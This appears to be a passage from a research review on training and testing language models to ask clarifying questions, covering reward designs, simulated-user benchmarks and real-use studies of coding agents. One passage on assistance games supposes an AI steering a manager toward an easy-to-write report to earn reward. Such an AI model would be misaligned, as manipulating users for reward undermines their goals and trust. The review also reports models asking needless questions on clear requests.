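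Zhang and colleagues' own test is less direct. They used a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to choose between clarifying questions. Training on its choices helped one of three small models and made little difference to the other two, so this reward model was not very good at picking useful questions. The test doesn't show whether it scores answers higher than questions, because it never compared the two.

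### Scoring the conversation instead of the reply

Zhang and colleagues address this by scoring a reply on how the rest of the conversation goes. They use factual questions for which people had found several correct answers, and treat each answer as the one a different user wanted. The model writes six clarifying questions. A simulated user answers each clarifying question once as each of these users, and the model gives a final answer each time. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.

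At the clinic, asking "Which of the three sessions is it?" would score 100%. Asking "Is it the vaccination session?" would score 70%, because after a "no" the analyst would guess general appointments and give the wrong report to managers who meant diabetes checks. Reporting on general appointments without asking would score 60%. When a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

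The table shows how well the final answers matched the expected ones, as F1 scores out of 100.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Same, plus scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Same, plus scores from the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

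Some of the improvement may not come from clarifying what the user meant. Asking also raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one correct answer. The simulated user had access to the expected answer, so its replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers removed replies that stated the answer. The clinic manager couldn't give such hints, because nobody has calculated the figures yet.

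The models in the last three rows had to ask a clarifying question. When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 56% of the questions and scored only 24.3. It had learned much more about what to ask than about when to ask. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate.

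Wu and colleagues extended the method to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model generate continuations of a few turns each, and the reply's reward is their average score. The score combines the quality of the result with a rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. This should encourage revision as well as questions, since a reply that builds in a wrong assumption scores poorly unless the model later corrects it. In the text-file example, the simulated user corrected the untrained model's assumptions, but the final program was still wrong.

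The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. Training raised the pass rate for programs from 11% to 13% and accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. Interactivity ratings rose far more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document writing, but the training had directly rewarded a similar rating. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the untrained model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

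Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. They began with a rough idea and talked to the assistant for at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People took the longest with the instructed model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." One user praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of," though another had to repeat information.

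That praise describes building a specification as well as recovering an existing one. But the participants rated documents they had just helped to write, and they may have been pleased with choices that were largely the assistant's.

### Rewarding the question itself

A score for a whole conversation doesn't identify which question helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this with a method called CIGAsk, which gives each question its own reward:

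log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. When the researchers instead used the model being trained to score its own questions, its final answers became much worse.

In one test question, the user wants a company's "operating loss carryforward amount," but the accounts list figures for both 2018 and 2019. Suppose the frozen copy gives the right figure a probability of 0.4. The model asks which period the user means, the user replies "2019," and the probability rises to 0.8. The model's question scores ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. A vaguer question, such as "Could you provide more context?", might only lead the user to repeat the request. If that raised the probability from 0.4 to 0.42, the question would score 0.05. If a misleading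 reply lowered the probability from 0.4 to 0.3, the question would score −0.29. CIGAsk multiplies these scores by 0.3 before adding them to the score for the final answer.

Developers can calculate this reward only during training because, unlike the expected information gain of a question at the clinic, it requires knowing the right answer.

It also says nothing about conversations in which the model never asks. CIGAsk therefore has a second reward for deciding correctly whether to ask:

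| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Taken at face value, these figures make asking worthwhile when the request has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) for asking and −0.3*p* for not asking, and the two are equal at *p* = 1/3. At the clinic, the threshold was about 4% for the full report, while asking about a quick draft was never worthwhile. A fixed reward can't reflect such differences in how much a mistake matters.

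To see what each reward contributed, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with and without them, then tested it on 1,952 questions about financial reports.

| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only for deciding whether to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Only for useful questions | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
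| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The last row fits poorly with the theory that models don't ask because raters score one reply at a time. That model could ask first and was rewarded for the answer it gave afterwards, so a useful question would have increased its reward. It still asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions. This is probably because it almost never asked before this stage, so training had few successful questions to reinforce. It had already learned from about 1,300 example conversations, but at that point it asked no questions in the test.

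Training models on examples of clarification can work better than this. *ClarifyCoder*, the method in *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), does this for programming. Its model asked questions in about 64% of cases on a test of incomplete programming problems.

Even with both rewards, CIGAsk asks too often. The model asks for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Since about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, about six in ten of its requests for clarification are unnecessary. The same method did much better with Google's Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones.

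Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train Qwen3 32B on HiL-Bench. Each question that addresses a planted gap earns 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1. At the end, the model also receives a reward equal to the fraction of the task's gaps it found. In a task with four gaps, a successful question therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, enough to offset five useless ones. Allowing that many useless questions seems generous for a quick job, but reasonable when one unresolved gap ruins hours of work.

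The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Both versions asked more relevant questions, found more of the gaps and passed more tasks. Each also improved on the kind of task it had not seen in training, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to notice when it can't resolve something alone. It may instead have learned that HiL-Bench tasks always have something missing, and how to word a question so that the tool accepts it, because every task in both sets had three to five gaps and the same tool for asking about them. Tasks with no gaps would help to distinguish these explanations.

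*Asking What Matters* trained a model that matched GPT-5 with fewer questions. During training, another model checked each set of questions in four steps: whether the issue already contained the answers, whether the questions were too generic or too similar, whether the user could answer them, and whether they concerned the kinds of information that most affect success. A set that failed a step earned no reward for that step or the later ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't reward the model for repaired programs because every set of questions would have required a full run by a coding agent, and a failed run wouldn't show what was wrong with the questions.

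| Training | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| Examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Rewards without the check on whether users could answer | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Rewards without the check on importance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| All four checks | 36.8% | 3.0 |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues take the third row as proof that unanswerable questions hurt the agent by cluttering its instructions. But GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable than those of the model in that row, and the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with them. Something besides answerability must have gone wrong when the researchers removed the check for it.

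### Finding gaps without retraining

Many developers can't retrain the models they use, but they can change the software around them. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a separate agent to detect missing information, so that the agent writing the code didn't have to. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system resolved 69.4% of underspecified programming tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

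*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found less benefit from the approach. It tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks with a list of questions worth asking. The models' questions had an average F1 score of 27.3% with the separate detector and 25.3% with an ordinary prompt. The two studies measured different things, and an agent that misses most of the list can still complete the task if it asks a few well-chosen questions.

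Fang and colleagues' own method tests whether the answer to a question would change the program. For each candidate question, the model imagines two plausible answers and writes three programs for each answer. The software runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, the majority output for one answer differs from the majority output for the other. At the clinic, programs that count slots during a doctor's leave would report 36 unbooked slots and programs that leave them out would report 28, so the method would keep the question about leave. It would drop a question about whether to read the diary by date or by doctor, because the count would be the same either way.

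This raised the average F1 to 41.2%. The method still found only 38% of the questions on the list, and writing six programs to vet one question takes a lot of computing. The method also can't detect whether the user cares about the difference.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead measures disagreement between models. Five models answer the same request, and the software groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy. The entropy is zero if all five agree and 0.72 bits (0.50 with natural logarithms) if one differs. With either logarithm, one differing answer puts the entropy above the paper's threshold of 0.45, which marks the request as unclear. Another model checks the request for missing details, and a further one decides whether that check conflicts with the entropy result. The system then picks the question whose simulated answer most reduces the disagreement.

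Five models may all make the same wrong assumption, or they may disagree because some lack the facts, in which case the user has nothing to clarify. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty about what the user wants separately from uncertainty in the model's predictions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction using prompts alone.

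CLAIM can work with unchanged models, but then needs many model calls per request. Yang and colleagues mainly used it to label about 10,000 training examples for an 8-billion-parameter model, which needs only one call per request. The table shows how often each system correctly decided whether to ask.

| Test set | Unchanged models with CLAIM's procedure | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 72.0% | 81.9% |
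| IN3 | 85.2% | 87.0% |
| CLAMBER | 59.6% | 65.2% |

The trained model did better than the procedure that labeled its training examples. On CLAMBER, which covers a broad range of topics, it was still wrong about a third of the time.

### Learning a goal that the person knows

The value of a question was a design choice in CIGAsk and HiL-Bench, but in an assistance game it follows from the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Fern and colleagues had described a similar model in 2014. A person and a machine work toward the same reward, which depends on a goal, θ, that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities based on what the person says and does.

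At the clinic, θ is the session the manager means, and the reward is the time the two of them save. Guessing loses 96 minutes on average and asking loses 10, so a machine that plays the game well will ask, even with no bonus for asking. It can also learn which session the manager means by watching what they do. Suppose the manager opens the diary for general appointments, which they would do with probability 0.8 if they meant that session and 0.2 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they mean general appointments rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86.

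Early experiments used small worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to list. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions and gives efficient methods for both the person and the machine. Over time, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

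The model fits the manager who knows which session they mean. It can also be stretched to fit the essay writer who recognizes the right tone only when they see it, if θ is a preference the writer can't describe but reveals by reacting to drafts. Kim and colleagues' simulated user works much like this.

An assistance game draws θ before the first move, and what the person does depends on it. But the manager had no view about a refilled slot whose replacement patient doesn't come, so there was no θ to draw. If the analyst shows two ways of counting such slots and the manager picks one, the machine would treat the choice as evidence of a preference the manager already had, even if the manager would have chosen differently had the analyst reversed the order of the options. CIGAsk and the training on HiL-Bench have the same limitation, since both calculate their rewards from answers fixed in advance.

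One could let θ change during the game, but then someone has to decide which version of the goal determines the reward. If the machine is rewarded for meeting the manager's final goal, it can earn a high reward by steering the manager toward a report that is easy to write. If it is rewarded for meeting the first goal, it should keep counting missed appointments even after the draft has shown that most of the empty slots were never booked.

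## Testing a model with simulated and real users

Tests usually fix the user's goal in advance, just as the training does. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, for example, built its test from detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into single details, with a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?" The researchers hid between 1 and 15 of the details and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its score was the share of the hidden details that its description contained.

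The researchers also ran each assistant without letting it ask anything, to see how much it could guess. Qwen3 8B recovered 14.8% of the hidden details this way, and a version trained to ask recovered 13.6%. When each could ask one question per hidden detail, Qwen3 8B recovered 27.7% and the trained version 78.2%. The trained version's advantage therefore came from its questions. Without this control, researchers could credit an assistant's questions for details it had guessed.

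### What a simulated user leaves out

| The usual simulated user | The clinic manager | What goes untested |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | Doesn't know the session's code | Whether people can answer the model's questions |
| Answers for as long as the test allows | Has a clinic to run | Whether the questions are worth the manager's time |
| Waits for a question | Objects when a figure looks wrong | Whether the model can use an objection |
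| Has every preference from the start | Had never thought about refilled slots whose replacement doesn't come | Whether the model can help someone decide |

Researchers have tried to make simulated users less obliging. In the photograph study, one simulated user stopped answering after a random number of questions, on average about two thirds of those allowed. The researchers also showed photographs to 76 real people and asked them to get a matching picture from an assistant, answering as many questions as they liked. How many they answered depended on the assistant. They answered an average of 4.90 questions from the untrained assistant and 2.81 from the trained one, although the trained one's pictures matched better. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

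*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) lets the simulated user inspect a coding agent's work and object to it. The user sends about seven messages per task and adds requirements in some of them, so an agent that finishes early can miss some. Kimi usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could ask for anything else.

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix, because automatic scoring requires a goal set before the model asks its first question.

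### How simulated users compare with people

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people solved a mathematics problem or wrote a document with one of nine models. The people rated each model from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the models.

To compare the two sets of ratings, the researchers averaged each set for each model at each level of difficulty or on each type of document. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of averages, which is 1 if both are in the same order. It was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents, and rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of the person it was playing.

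Without a profile, the simulated students wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for the real ones. But each profile came from the conversation the simulator was supposed to imitate, so agreement might be lower for new people. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same model, their ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases.

Two later studies used τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the customer's instructions for 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulator.

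| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, partly because the simulators volunteered more information and stayed cooperative when it made mistakes.

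A lower success rate with a simulator doesn't prove that the simulator is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants did much worse with simulators trained on real users' messages, and presents this as a sign that cooperative simulators hide assistants' weaknesses. But Zhou and colleagues also found a lower success rate with UserLM-8B, a simulator designed to write like a user, than with people, and attributed this to its trouble following the customer's instructions. Prompting isn't an easy way to make simulators more realistic either. When they told GPT-5-mini how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

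In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose the tasks by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users, taking three at each of six rates from 0% to 100%, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. With people in the United States, its average was 45.2%.

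That difference is small overall but larger for some groups of tasks. The agent had never completed the hardest tasks with a simulated user but completed 30.8% of them with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably explains part of the first gap, because the researchers judged difficulty from five runs, and an agent that succeeds one time in five fails all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵). The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that testing with a single simulated user can't reveal.

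The causes of failure differed too. The researchers blamed the user in 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 failed conversations with simulated users. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them, and an agent that asked a question at the right moment might have caught some of these mistakes.

The choice of simulator can also affect scores. GPT-4o's success rate across all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), by contrast, the scores of an agent using GPT-5.5 varied by only about two points when the simulator changed.

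A test's rule for success may not match people's judgment, even when real people take part. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench counted as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it counted as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The people in both τ-bench studies played customers whose wishes someone else had written down, so these comparisons are still about recovering a specification that already exists.

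### Questions and corrections in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, but Anthropic's text doesn't give these figures. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, perhaps because experienced users more often let Claude work without approving each step.

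| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Tests that remove details from a request mainly cover the 13%. Offering a choice between approaches can be closer to building a specification, because the user may have had no preference before seeing the options. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and a question might have brought some of these out earlier. Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. Claude itself classified these reasons, and the study didn't measure whether its questions were useful.

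Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. They found that agents rarely stopped to ask questions. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and objected afterwards in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, but comparing questions with interruptions makes the agent look better than it is, because users make most of their corrections after it has stopped.

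*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions, many of them from SWE-chat, into a test. After each of the agent's turns, a simulated user compares the agent's progress with what the real user wanted and decides whether to speak. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of seven models, passing 63% of tasks with 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax 2.7 did worst, passing 40% with 2.17. The link between success and fewer corrections is unsurprising, because both depend on how many mistakes the agent makes. The correction count is more useful for comparing models with similar success rates.

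When four people had to pick the real user from pairs of conversations, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, so they couldn't reliably tell them apart. But for most models, the simulated user conveyed only 72 to 74% of what the original user had requested, with some requests weighted more than others. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) sorts simulated users' errors into asking too early, asking for extra work, staying silent when the real user stepped in, and leaving a request out. Its ranking of coding agents was closer than SWE-Together's to a ranking based on real users' sessions (0.80 compared with 0.60, where 1 is the same order).

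SWE-Together also largely leaves out sessions in which people were still working out what they wanted, because the researchers kept fewer than 1% of sessions, all with clear goals and results they could check.

### When an assistant asks real people first

Zheng and colleagues controlled what the assistant wrote to see how its questions affected people's judgment. Each person received one reply that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them. The table shows how often people accepted a reply unchanged.

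| Reply | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Breaks a requirement | 39% | 52% |

The gap in acceptance rates between correct and faulty replies was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. The questions therefore made people accept both kinds of reply more often but hardly improved their ability to tell them apart. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. An assistant might make a mistake in a covered part by asking whether someone wants to install a smart lock themselves, respecting the answer, and then missing the installation deadline. The parts that questions cover therefore need particularly careful checking.

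People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. These figures exclude the time spent answering the questions, so they don't show that asking saved time overall.

The photograph study did measure the whole exchange. People took an average of 440 seconds with the trained assistant and 534 with the untrained one, even though the trained one's questions were about 21 words longer. Its final pictures were also slightly closer to the photographs. Both assistants asked questions, so the experiment shows that better questions help but doesn't test whether asking is better than guessing. People could also see the photograph throughout, whereas the clinic manager had no finished report to look at. The people who wrote documents with CollabLLM had no such target either, and they still finished sooner than those who used the untrained model.

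### How to judge a model

Someone choosing a model for their own work can run a small test that records its conduct as well as its results.

1. Write at least 20 typical tasks with full specifications. Remove a detail that would change the result from half of them, and leave the rest complete to catch needless questions.
2. Run every task with and without an instruction to ask when something is unclear. The person answering should object to visible mistakes and say "I don't know" when a real user wouldn't know.
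3. Count useful and useless questions separately.
4. Change a requirement halfway through a few tasks. Check that the result meets the new requirement and still meets the old ones that remain. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) likewise scores new and original requirements together.
5. List the gaps that the model filled itself, and note which of these assumptions it stated.
6. Repeat a sample of easy and hard tasks with real people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and see whether the same model still comes out ahead. Let some people bring a task they haven't fully worked out, and ask them a week later whether they stand by the result.

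The results in the next table are invented. Two models attempt 20 tasks without being told to ask questions. Ten of the tasks are each missing one detail, and the user changes a requirement in four of the others.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks done correctly | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Complete and unchanged tasks | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tasks with a changed requirement | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
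| Tasks with a missing detail | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Useful questions | 5 | 0 |
| Useless questions | 3 | 0 |
| Stated assumptions | 3, of which 2 wrong | 0 |
| Silent assumptions | 2, both wrong | 10, of which 4 wrong |

At the clinic, a question took 10 minutes, a wrong assumption took 60 if the analyst had stated it, and an unstated one took 240. At those rates, the missing details took up 680 minutes for Model A's user (8 × 10 + 2 × 60 + 2 × 240) and 960 for Model B's (4 × 240). Each model also failed one of the other tasks. Model A remains the better choice unless a question takes more than 45 minutes.

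The second run could change that choice. Suppose Model B, when given the instruction, asks useful questions about eight of the ten gaps, and Model A still asks about only five. Model B might then suit a developer who can add the instruction to every conversation, while Model A would suit people who type a request and expect the model to ask about what is missing.

Twenty tasks are enough to reveal a model's habits, such as never asking questions, but too few to measure its success rate precisely. A model that gets 15 of 20 right could have a true success rate from about 51% to 91%, so a close decision needs more tasks and several runs of each.
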